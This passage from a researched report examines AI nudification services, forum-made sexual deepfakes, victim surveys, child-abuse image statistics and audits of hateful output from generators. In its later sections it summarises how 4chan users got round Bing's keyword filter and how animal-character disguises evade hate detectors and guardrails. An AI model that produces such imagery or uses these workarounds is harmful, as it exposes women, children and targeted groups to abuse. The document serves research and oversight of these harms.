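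Checks on customers' ages are weak too. British law has required pornography sites to have robust age checks since July 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and online harm, reports in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that of 163 sites accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, two verified age, 61 asked visitors to click a button and 100 had no age check.

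The services promise their customers more privacy than they give the women in the pictures. Of the 29 apps Williams studied, 28 had a privacy policy, which typically said the app would soon delete the images. Almost half offered a way to have an image taken down, but a woman can use it only if she knows that the image exists and which app made it. Customers may not get the privacy they are promised either. Gibson and colleagues could open an account on 17 sites, but only one of those sites let them delete it.

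### How customers find them

More than half of the visits to the ten most popular sites in ISD's study were direct, meaning that the traffic data did not identify a search engine, link or advertisement that led the visitor there. About a quarter came from unpaid search results and 16% from links on other websites. Social media accounted for 3.6%, or almost 5.8 million visits in three months, and YouTube was the largest social media source.

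Customers also recruit new customers. Five of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied gave users two or three free images for bringing in a new user. Eight had affiliate programmes, which pay selected promoters a share of what their recruits spend, usually between 25% and 50%. One site in ISD's study claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions at rates of up to 40%. If so, recruited customers spent at least $6.5 million there (2.6 ÷ 0.4). But the site uses this claim to attract promoters, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

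In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) searched 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content and found 3,683 that mentioned a commercial nudification app. Of the 1,543 users who wrote them, 1,021 had shared a referral link, on average only two or three times each. One of the 3,683 contained the word "consent". Mentions of the most popular app fell sharply after it changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel rewards, which suggests that many of the posts were written mainly to earn free credits.

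Paid advertising brings in fewer visitors but reaches people who were not looking for such a service. Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025 and at least 11,000 more in the first eight months of 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*).

Some of these advertisements lead to disguised apps. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) reports that a WIRED investigation in November 2026 found more than 400 connected apps and domains posing as services such as language tutors and workout coaches. Once installed, an app contacted a server that controlled whether it showed the harmless version or a hidden generator of sexual images. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms seems to have been one trigger for the hidden version, so an app reviewer who downloaded the app directly might see nothing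 wrong. Apple removed 19 of the apps, and Meta says it banned the operator in 2025.

### Mainstream suppliers and obscure owners

Nudification sites depend on ordinary technology companies. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites for Indicator in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. They found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and that visitors could log in to 53 with a Google account. In ISD's larger sample, Cloudflare served 104 of 181 sites. ISD says there is no indication that these suppliers know that nudification sites use their services.

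Sites that host the finished images have similar suppliers. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study in which Morgan, Farid and Nightingale checked 400 web addresses and found 88 sites with non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, 38 of which were dedicated to it.

Operators take the most trouble to hide when collecting payment. Of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied, 17 accepted cryptocurrency and five accepted nothing else. Other sites displayed the logos of familiar card companies, but ISD examined 28 sites closely and found that card payments often went through an intermediary that converted them to cryptocurrency. The customer sees a normal checkout page, but the card company may not be able to tell what the payment is for. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruited people to accept payments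 through their personal accounts and pass the money on.

The websites also outnumber the businesses behind them. Among the 28 sites, ISD found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, judging by signs such as identical site icons. An operator with several domains loses little when one closes. Five of the sites Gibson and colleagues studied rented their model to other sellers for $20 to $299 a month.

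### Estimates of traffic and revenue

Operators don't publish their accounts, so outsiders estimate traffic using data from analytics firms such as SimilarWeb. The estimates depend heavily on which sites they include.

| | Period | Sites | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | October 2025 | Ten of the top sites it tracks | More than 10 million visits |
| ISD | December 2025 to February 2026 | The ten with the most visitors | 161 million visits in three months |
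| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |

The first row comes from Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). ISD's ten sites had about 54 million visits a month, roughly five times as many as Indicator's ten. Growth could explain some of that gap, but most of it is probably due to ISD's broader definition. Besides services that advertise undressing, ISD counted face-swapping tools, photo editors and clothes changers that lacked adequate safeguards. Many people presumably use those for harmless pictures. ISD's 40.1 million may also count people more than once if they visit several sites.

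Nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online and had millions of users in the EU on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on these tools took effect, according to Indicator's most recent report, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

Revenue is harder to estimate. Lakatos and Mantzarlis produced what they believe is the first revenue estimate for the websites, which *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gives as just over $36 million. They examined the business models of 85 sites by hand and combined the results with data from several outside platforms. Because the companies hide their payments, the estimate is an informed guess, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

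Phone apps are a separate market. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports, using data from the analytics firm AppMagic, that the apps found by searching Apple's and Google's stores had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue. Thirty-one of the apps were rated suitable for minors. The download and revenue totals cover all uses of the apps, so they can't be added to the figure for websites or read as a count of fake nudes.

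### ClothOff

ClothOff, one of the best-known services, shows how hard it is to hold an owner responsible. In *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (February 2024), Bellingcat traced the many domains behind ClothOff and three other nudification services and concluded that all four belonged to one loosely affiliated network. ClothOff sent payments through fake websites so that it could use companies such as PayPal, which banned some of those sites several times.

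The company behind the service is registered in the British Virgin Islands. *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* have reported that its employees are in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. By July 2025 it owned at least ten similar services, had an annual budget of about €3 million and planned to expand its marketing in western Europe.

ClothOff's terms require customers to promise not to use other people's pictures without consent, and the company has said on its website that processing images of minors is "impossible". Court records in Spain contradict the claim about minors. In a 2023 case, police investigated ClothOff images of at least 20 girls aged 11 to 17, and fifteen boys later received suspended sentences for distributing CSAM.

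The San Francisco city attorney sued ClothOff and 15 other sites in August 2024. In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued ClothOff, alleging that another student at her school had used it to make fake nudes of her, and asked the court to shut it down. Italy's data protection authority banned ClothOff from processing Italian users' data the same month. ClothOff's main domain had 1.98 million visits that October, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, according to Indicator. The lawsuits had not driven customers away by then, and news coverage of them may have attracted some.

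### MrDeepFakes and the forums

Before software could make a sexual deepfake from one photograph, most were made by hobbyists with some skill. Their main meeting place was MrDeepFakes, which opened in 2018, the year Reddit banned its own deepfake forum. Members used face-swapping software to put celebrities into pornographic videos, and could also pay each other to make videos. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that the site had more than 650,000 users. Another count puts the figure at 12 million monthly users in November 2023, presumably including people who watched without registering.

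MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. Its operators blamed the loss of data and of an unnamed "critical service provider". Within days, CBC News, Bellingcat and two Danish news outlets identified a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind the site.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the forum 4chan where people request sexual images. Most 4chan users post anonymously.

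| | MrDeepFakes | The 4chan board |
|---|---|---|
| People allowed as targets | Celebrities only | Anyone |
| Who usually chooses the target | The maker | The person making the request |
| Payment | Free videos and paid commissions | Mostly free, with some paid commissions in private |
| Usual method | Face-swapping, which took skill | Open image and video models, often with one photograph |

### Counting fakes on one board

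Cui and colleagues collected posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026, which contained 49,874 images and videos. Many were ordinary photographs attached to requests, so the researchers had to separate out the AI-made sexual content.

The researchers ran the images through three classifiers. The first discarded images that were not sexually explicit. The second, a commercial detector, flagged 13,539 of the remaining images as AI-generated. That detector tends to miss real photographs in which only the clothing has changed, so the researchers trained a third classifier to find those, and it flagged another 2,363. They also watched a random sample of 200 videos, judged that more than 98% were AI-made sexual content, and counted all 8,203 videos. The total was 24,105 items, 34% of them video.

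The shortcut probably added fewer than 200 mistakes. The method also included no check that the person in a fully generated picture was real, so an invented woman would have been counted, most likely as a non-celebrity. That should be fairly rare on a board where people mainly ask for pictures of real women.

Another classifier then used two copies of Google's Gemini model, one to label whether the person in each item was a celebrity and the other to check the label. Anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform counted as a celebrity. By this measure, 55.8% of all items and 60.3% of videos showed people who were not celebrities.

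The classifier correctly classified 88 of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand. If all of its mistakes were celebrities it failed to recognise, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 44%, rather than the 55.8% it found. If all of its mistakes were non-celebrities it took for celebrities, the share would be about 68%. Most of the items therefore probably showed ordinary people, but this is not certain.

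### Have the targets changed?

Cui and colleagues compare their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier work and conclude that nudification has moved from celebrities to ordinary people. The choice of website could explain much of the gap, which is too large to come from any plausible classifier error. Earlier research looked mainly at MrDeepFakes, which accepted only celebrities, and at model-sharing sites, where adapters for famous women attract the most downloads. A site that bans private targets will have few of them, even if many people want such images. Some demand for images of private people existed by 2019, when British *GQ* reported on a deepfake of someone a MrDeepFakes user knew.

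Even within 4chan, the measured share of requests that concern private individuals depends heavily on the board and the method. On the board Cui and colleagues studied, three quarters of 16,876 requests concerned non-celebrities. Medeiros and colleagues studied 282,154 posts from a different board, written between June and November 2025, and labelled 6,098 as requests about celebrities and only 190 as requests about private individuals. They analysed only text, so they would have missed a private person whose photograph was posted without explanation.

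A real shift is still plausible. Older tools needed many pictures of the target, which are easy to find for celebrities, while newer tools may need only one. Measuring the change would require counts taken several years apart from the same board, or from boards with the same rules.

### Requesters, makers and teachers

Most people on these boards who want an image of someone they know can't make it themselves. They post her photograph, describe what they want and wait for someone else to make it. Some want sexual gratification, and others want to humiliate or punish her. ISD found one user who asked for pictures of a teacher to endanger her job.

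Many people who request images don't receive any. Cui and colleagues used face recognition to look for the same person elsewhere in the thread, and found a matching image for 22.6% of requests. They think the true rate is higher, because the software fails on unclear faces. Medeiros and colleagues found that 0.4% of requests for images succeeded on the board they studied. They relied on the text of replies, and their classifier for actions missed many cases, so the 0.4% is a minimum and can't be compared with the 22.6%.

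A small group of makers supplies a good part of what appears. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five items. These accounts made 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and one of them made 780. The rest came from anonymous users and from people who posted less, so nobody can tell how many makers there were.

The most active makers also influence who becomes a target. They started the five threads with the most requests, and six of the top ten set rules for requesters. Some accepted only requests for fakes of private individuals, or asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, which makes it easier to connect the fake with her. Other users admire the makers, and some makers use their free images to advertise paid work in private groups.

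Other users teach people to make fakes by sharing tools or instructions. Such posts make up only 1.3% of the total in Medeiros and colleagues' data, but they get more replies than most. The researchers followed 71 named users who began by chatting or asking and later posted fakes of their own. Forty of them (56%) had exchanged messages with a teacher first. This doesn't prove that the teaching led them to post fakes, since people who already intend to make images are the most likely to ask for help. Of the 61 makers of fakes that Cui and colleagues studied on the board, 17 also gave others technical advice on making them.

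## How many people are targeted by AI-made sexual imagery?

Nobody knows how many people appear in the estimated three million sexualised images Grok generated, because one woman can appear in hundreds of them. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations rather than people, and the figure for non-celebrities on one 4chan board is the share of images that show them.

Surveys are the most direct way to count the people targeted. In two large surveys of adults, 2.2% and 7% said they had been targeted. Surveys of children and teenagers have found rates of about 4% to 6%, though they covered different periods. These figures leave out victims who never found out about the imagery.

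### Surveys of adults

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about "deepfake pornography". Of the respondents, 2.2% said they had been victims and 1.8% said they had victimized someone else. Respondents considered such imagery harmful, although public awareness of it was still low.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found that almost a quarter of respondents across ten countries had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, which includes taking or sharing real pictures without consent. Threats to share a picture were the most common form, and altered images, including deepfakes, were the least common.

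A newer survey, led by RMIT University in Melbourne, found a much higher rate among more than 7,200 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% said someone had used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without consent, shared such an image, or threatened to release one since they turned 18. Google, which has its own image generators, was a partner in the project, according to RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*.

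The share of victims likely grew somewhat over the two years, because the tools became cheaper and easier to use, but the two results are not enough to conclude that it tripled. The surveys covered different countries, and a question about "deepfake pornography" may bring fewer experiences to mind than one that mentions altered pictures and threats.

More men than women reported this abuse (10.2% against 3.8%), which is surprising because nudification sites overwhelmingly specialise in women. One possible reason is that the survey included threats, and people who extort money with sexual images often target males. In 2026, 95% of the extortion cases that under-18s reported to a British helpline involved boys, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, though that figure isn't limited to AI-made images. Women may also be less likely to know they have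 been targeted, since strangers on a forum can share a fake for years without the person in it finding out. Both explanations are guesses. The women who reported abuse described worse effects than the men did, including fear for their safety.

Careless answers can also distort survey estimates of rare experiences. Suppose 4% of respondents click through a survey without reading it, and half of them tick "yes". That would add two percentage points to the result, nearly as much as the entire rate Umbach and colleagues found. Researchers try to screen out careless respondents but are unlikely to catch all of them.

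### Surveys of children and teenagers

The broadest estimate for children comes from a study by UNICEF, the anti-exploitation network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL. At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, according to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026). In some of the countries, this was one child in 25.

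The researchers did not hear from 1.2 million children. They surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, along with a parent or carer, in household samples designed to cover all or nearly all of the country. They then scaled up each national rate using population figures and estimates of how many children use the internet. In a country with a rate of one in 25, the estimate depends on about 40 children who said yes. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of

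40 ± 1.96 × √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 28 to 52

or 2.8% to 5.2% of the children surveyed. That is precise enough to show that the problem is not confined to a few notorious schools, but too imprecise to rank countries with similar rates.

The child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States for its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, according to FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns*. That would be about 70 people if the share applies to the whole sample. One in eight personally knew someone who had been targeted, according to Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* (2025).

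The second of these figures is a poor guide to the number of victims. If one girl in a school of 800 is targeted and everybody hears about it, all the other pupils can truthfully say they know a victim. Questions about perpetrators have the same weakness. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) reports that in an earlier Thorn survey, between one in nine and one in five American students knew of classmates who had made fake nudes. Many of these students may have had the same few classmates in mind.

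Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) is based on its most recent survey, of 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in late 2025. It gives no separate rate for deepfakes. By Thorn's usual definition, 34% of teenagers had an online sexual interaction, such as a request for nude photos. The figure is 45% when deepfake nudes, extortion and the sharing of nudes are included. The 11-point difference comes from the wider definition, so it isn't evidence of growth, and it includes teenagers who made or shared images as well as those who appeared in them.

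An Australian survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in early 2026 found that AI featured in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse. It was the first survey to measure AI's role in such abuse at a population level, according to ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*. *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), by Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney, reports that at least one in 25 respondents had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. The study's report equates this to at least one young person in every final-year classroom, but that person could be the friend of a victim at another school. The share of respondents who were victims themselves must be lower than the combined figure, unless everyone with a victimised friend was also a victim.

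### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. Its analysts assess each item against UK law, so its figures are more reliable than unchecked reports from the public. However, the figures cover only what the analysts found, so they don't measure how much exists.

IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that analysts confirmed 4,586 realistic AI-made images of child sexual abuse in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images they recorded. Girls appeared in 97% of cases. The largest change was in AI-made videos, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (IWF, 2026). IWF put 65% of these in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

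AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse totalled 8,029, up 14% from 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies a 2024 total of about 7,040 (8,029 ÷ 1.14), nearly all of it still images. The number of reports containing such material grew much faster, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

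| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-made CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Still images | About 7,030 | 4,586 | About −35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |

A newspaper could therefore accurately report that, in the same year, AI-made CSAM had soared, grown modestly or, for still images, fallen by a third. The switch to video is the most important of these changes, and counting a video and a still image as one item each understates it.

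*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the analysts found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. The monthly rate was nearly three times that of 2025, which was a low year for still images, and about 1.8 times that of 2024.

One discovery can also shift totals this small. IWF notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child, so a single website could account for much of a year's rise. IWF's analysts search for material as well as handling reports, and they are likely to find more when they spend more time searching.

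### The 1.5 million American reports

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from technology companies, has published a far more dramatic series. It received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the last jump had nothing to do with AI-made images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives this breakdown for 2025:

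| What the reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, which contained no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Use of AI on a CSAM file, with no written prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
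| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | More than 133,000 |

Amazon had scanned the data it was collecting to train AI models and reported anything that seemed to match known CSAM. Training a model on such material is a serious matter, but the material would show the abuse of real children and was not made with AI.

In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported that there had been 485,000 AI-related reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the first half of that year, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made material. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for different reasons.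 Amazon also said it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced a high percentage of false positives, so many of its reports may not have concerned CSAM.

Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for flooding NCMEC with reports that police couldn't use, and NCMEC for having an ambiguous form and not correcting the public's impression. Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

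Pfefferkorn is right about Amazon's reports, but NCMEC's later breakdown suggests that her conclusion that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-made CSAM is too strong. Without Amazon, the 2025 total is still between 330,000 and 400,000 reports, at least four times the 2024 total.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM. That figure equals the sum of three rows in the table, and four fifths of it comes from the row for reports that included no written prompt. Only about 7,000 reports, or 0.5% of the widely cited 1.5 million, are in the category for users who generated or possessed such material.

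Companies labelled a great deal of real material as AI-related, and they also missed most of the material that was AI-made. NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received between 2023 and 2025 as AI-generated. The companies had labelled just over 11,000 that way.

### Why images cannot be converted into people

NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-made CSAM. Dividing the 158,000 files by this number would not give a meaningful average per child, because the count leaves out victims who have not been identified. The files also include many pictures of the same child, and may include pictures of children who do not exist.

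Copying inflates counts of images. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, as were 28% of the videos. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. These figures mostly concern CSAM made without AI, but people can copy AI-made files just as easily. AI also makes it harder to estimate the number of victims from unique images, because someone can generate a thousand different pictures of one girl.

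Counts of people targeted are more likely to be too low than too high. Among the young people who told Thorn that they had made fake nudes, 27% said they kept them to themselves, according to Education Week (2025). The people in those pictures wouldn't know about them, so they would answer "no" if a survey asked whether they had been targeted. Some people who do know tell nobody. In Thorn's latest survey, one in five minors who had an online sexual interaction of any kind told nobody about it.

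Reports can also increase because of new rules or greater attention. After a 2024 American law required companies to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children, reports to NCMEC rose in a year by 158% for enticement and 323% for sex trafficking. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the law. New attention to AI could also increase reports, since companies build ways to detect problems once they start to worry about them.

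Report Remove, a British service that lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves, comes closer to counting victims. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). IWF analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports involved material illegal under UK law. The monthly rate of reports has roughly doubled, but the service began asking about fakes only in 2025, and more children may have heard of it. Its definition of fakes also includes images edited without AI. The total is far smaller than the survey estimates, which suggests that few victims use the service.

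### What it does to victims

Almost 87% of the victims in the RMIT survey reported an effect on their lives, such as on their health and well-being, relationships, work or finances. Children who contact the British helpline Childline about fake images are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn", according to Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the charity that runs the helpline.

Some victims withdraw from public life. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whose face appeared in a fake pornographic video in 2018, wrote later that year that she had censored herself and become much more cautious about what she posted. Such self-censorship also harms readers who never saw the video, and a survey that measures only distress would miss it.

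One pupil with a phone can harm dozens of others and disrupt a whole school. At a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, pupils walked out of class in November 2024 after learning of fake nudes of dozens of girls. Parents accused the school of failing to act on an early warning, and its head and board president both left. Banerji (2026) reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that teachers are also targets and that many educators still know little about the risk.

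NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image, so the extortionist made one with AI and used it to demand real ones. Teenagers are usually advised never to send anyone an intimate photograph, but following that advice no longer fully protects them. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after financial extortion over sexual images, though it does not say how many of those cases involved AI.

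All of these harms can occur even if nobody believes the image is real. On X, women demanded the removal of Grok's fakes even though readers could see the original photograph above each one. A girl whose classmates have all seen a fake nude of her has to face them at school the next day, even if they know an app made it. An extortionist only needs the victim to fear that a parent or employer will see the picture.

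A fake can still do much more harm when people believe it is real. The women who took part in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) mainly feared that a fake could quickly spread and pass as credible evidence. Where a community punishes women for sexual conduct, a convincing fake can end a woman's marriage or put her in danger, and a correction may come too late to help.

### Who makes the images, and why

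In the ten-country survey, 1.8% of respondents admitted to making or sharing such images. The true figure is probably higher, since respondents had reason to lie. Umbach and other researchers later asked 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about making AI-generated intimate images without consent, sharing them and threatening to share them. Perpetrators often saw their actions as a joke, according to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*.

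This may partly be an excuse, but it fits what is known about teenagers. The creators in Thorn's 2025 survey said the tools were easy to get. More than half had shared the images with friends or people at school, and over 30% had made images of minors, who may well have been classmates. The sample included few creators, so these percentages are rough.

Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, found that people judged AI-made sexual images differently depending on who the target was, the target's relationship to the maker and what the maker did with the image. Someone who makes a fake of a celebrity for private use may therefore expect less disapproval than someone who posts one of an ex-girlfriend.

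In many of the AI-made CSAM cases where NCMEC knows who the victim is, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Offenders in extortion cases are more often strangers, and they usually want money or more images. IWF has found subscription sites that let customers generate CSAM from a choice of models of children, some clearly based on known victims of earlier abuse.

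## How is hateful material generated, and how much of it circulates?

Hateful material attacks a whole group, so unlike a fake nude, it often has no single victim who can find and report it. In audits from 2025 and 2026, image and video generators complied with most of the researchers' hateful requests. People have also published thousands of text models with weakened or missing refusals. These findings concern what models can produce, and there is much less evidence on how much AI-made hate people post.

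### Why hate is harder to recognise than nudity

A classifier can recognise nudity from what a picture shows, but recognising hate often requires context about what the picture refers to. For example, a drawing of an octopus is usually harmless, but Nazi propagandists drew Jews as octopuses to suggest a conspiracy. Extremists also keep adopting new symbols, which classifiers trained earlier do not recognise. As with deception, the harm may also lie in a caption that someone adds later.

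A racist picture, like a slur, can appear in a threat or in a history lesson. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, took 30 racist images from Wikimedia Commons, a public archive that teachers also use. Satirists imitate the material they mock, and people who answer hate instead of removing it (counter-speech) often have to quote it.

Chu and colleagues studied images that replace a member of the targeted group with an animal or toy character, a disguise with a long history. People can usually still recognise the racist stereotype, but classifiers often miss it. In one pair of matching pictures, a classifier scored the version with a person at 0.734 for hatefulness and the version with a cat at 0.342, apparently because it had relied on the person's face. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the failure, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

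They then tested five detectors on 4,370 such pictures, all judged hateful by human reviewers. The best detector, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, recognised 73.9% of them and the weakest 28%, while 10.4% got past all five. In an earlier, easier test, neither of two commercial moderation services flagged any of the 30 original images, which showed people.

Detectors built for this disguise do better. Chu and colleagues converted the characters back into people before classifying the picture, and separately fine-tuned a detector on examples. On a mix of hateful and harmless pictures, the two methods had F1 scores of 0.962 and 0.979, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The best existing detector scored 0.864. But the researchers knew which disguise to look for, and people who make hateful images can switch to another.

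### The 4chan campaign of 2023

In early October 2023, 4chan users began making racist images in bulk with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, one of the products linked to the Taylor Swift images a few months later. The tool had just switched to OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which handled complex requests better than its rivals. The campaign was coordinated, according to 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes a guide circulated on the site that advised people to make their images funny, provocative and easy to understand.

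Microsoft's product refused some requests outright, apparently by searching them for forbidden words, and also checked the pictures it generated. Bellingcat found that it refused the best-known Nazi terms but often accepted more specialised ones. Another test produced a cartoon version of an execution by the jihadist group Islamic State from a request that never mentioned the group, so a list of forbidden names could not have caught the request.

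The size of the campaign is uncertain. Bellingcat cites 254 posts on 4chan's politics board that mentioned the generator's web address in the first days of October. Media Matters, an American media watchdog, found that users had shared a link to the generator hundreds of times, with more than 100,000 replies in total. Many of the replies seemed to include an AI-made image, but none of these figures is a count of hateful images.

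### Audits of image and video generators

Early tests often counted all kinds of unsafe images together. In 2023, for example, 14.56% of the images that four generators made from a range of prompts were unsafe. This figure is a poor measure of how much hateful material they produce, because it also includes sexual, violent, disturbing and political images. Newer audits test hateful requests separately.

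In the largest part of their audit, Chu and colleagues described 35 hateful scenes from 4chan in words, replacing the people with animals or a toy character, and asked eight image generators to draw them. They also asked generators to make the same replacement in the 30 archive images, either in one step or over two conversation turns. Of 14,250 requests, 12,584 (88.3%) produced a picture that human reviewers judged hateful.

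| Share of requests that produced a hateful picture | OpenAI's GPT Image 2 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from a description | 66.6% | 97.2% | 94.0% to 99.3% |
| Editing an image | 68.0% | 84.0% | 79.8% to 88.0% |
| Editing in a conversation | 75.3% | 81.1% | 78.4% (one model) |

GPT Image 2 did best mainly because it refused more often. It drew a picture for 55.8% of the English descriptions and 77.3% of the Chinese ones. This gap fits the suspicion that guardrails are weaker in languages for which a provider has fewer examples, though the other models' results hardly differed between the two languages.

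The 88.3% figure probably overstates how often these products comply with hateful requests in general, because every request used a disguise that detectors handle badly. Chu and colleagues also reached the commercial models through developer interfaces, which may have fewer protections than the consumer apps. The reviewers had seen a version of each scene with people in it, so they may have recognised references that an ordinary viewer would miss. The researchers tried to limit this by requiring a recognisable hateful cue in the new picture itself.

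Results also depend on who judges the pictures. In OpenAI's own tests of its later Images 2.5, an automated grader rated most pictures from hateful prompts as safe. Chu and colleagues' reviewers judged at least nine in ten of GPT Image 2's pictures hateful. The two tests used different prompts and models, so their results don't contradict each other. But if the best detector misses a quarter of hateful pictures in one test, an automated grader may well miss some in another.

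The fullest test of video generators comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Between August and October 2025, its analysts gave 50 antisemitic, extremist or otherwise hateful prompts to four video generators (*Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*).

| Video generator | Prompts refused | Prompts not refused |
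|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sora 2 | 30 | 20 (40%) |
| Google's Veo 3 | 10 | 40 (80%) |
| Hedra's Character-3 | 2 | 48 (96%) |
| OpenAI's Sora 1 | 0 | 50 (100%) |

Many of the failures involved references that take specialised knowledge to recognise. All four generators made a cartoon of a child in a shirt that praised an online network known for exploiting children, whose name most people would not know. Every generator except Sora 2 also complied with a request that was much easier to spot, based openly on the medieval myth that Jews consume blood. ADL recommends that companies hire people who follow extremist language, which would help with the obscure references but is not needed to recognise the blood myth.

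Sora 2's lead may be partly because ADL had shared some prompts with OpenAI after testing Sora earlier that year. The new version refused several of them. ADL also counted refusals rather than hateful videos, and some of the videos matched the request poorly. The test is now more than a year old.

Bouchaud found extremist images that ordinary users had obtained from Grok, whereas audits use requests that researchers wrote. His sample of 20,000 pictures from the last week of 2025 included Nazi flags, SS insignia, Hitler, and Islamic State flags and executions. France and Germany strictly regulate the distribution of such material. Bouchaud did not count the extremist pictures, so there could be a handful or several hundred. He also did not sort them by purpose, so some, such as those of Hitler, may be mockery.

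### Text models without refusals

Mainstream chatbots vary a good deal in how they handle hateful text. ADL held more than 25,000 chats with six language models in 2025, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. Grok did worst at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The ranking covers how well a model recognises and answers hate as well as whether it produces it, so it doesn't show how often a model complies with requests for hateful content.

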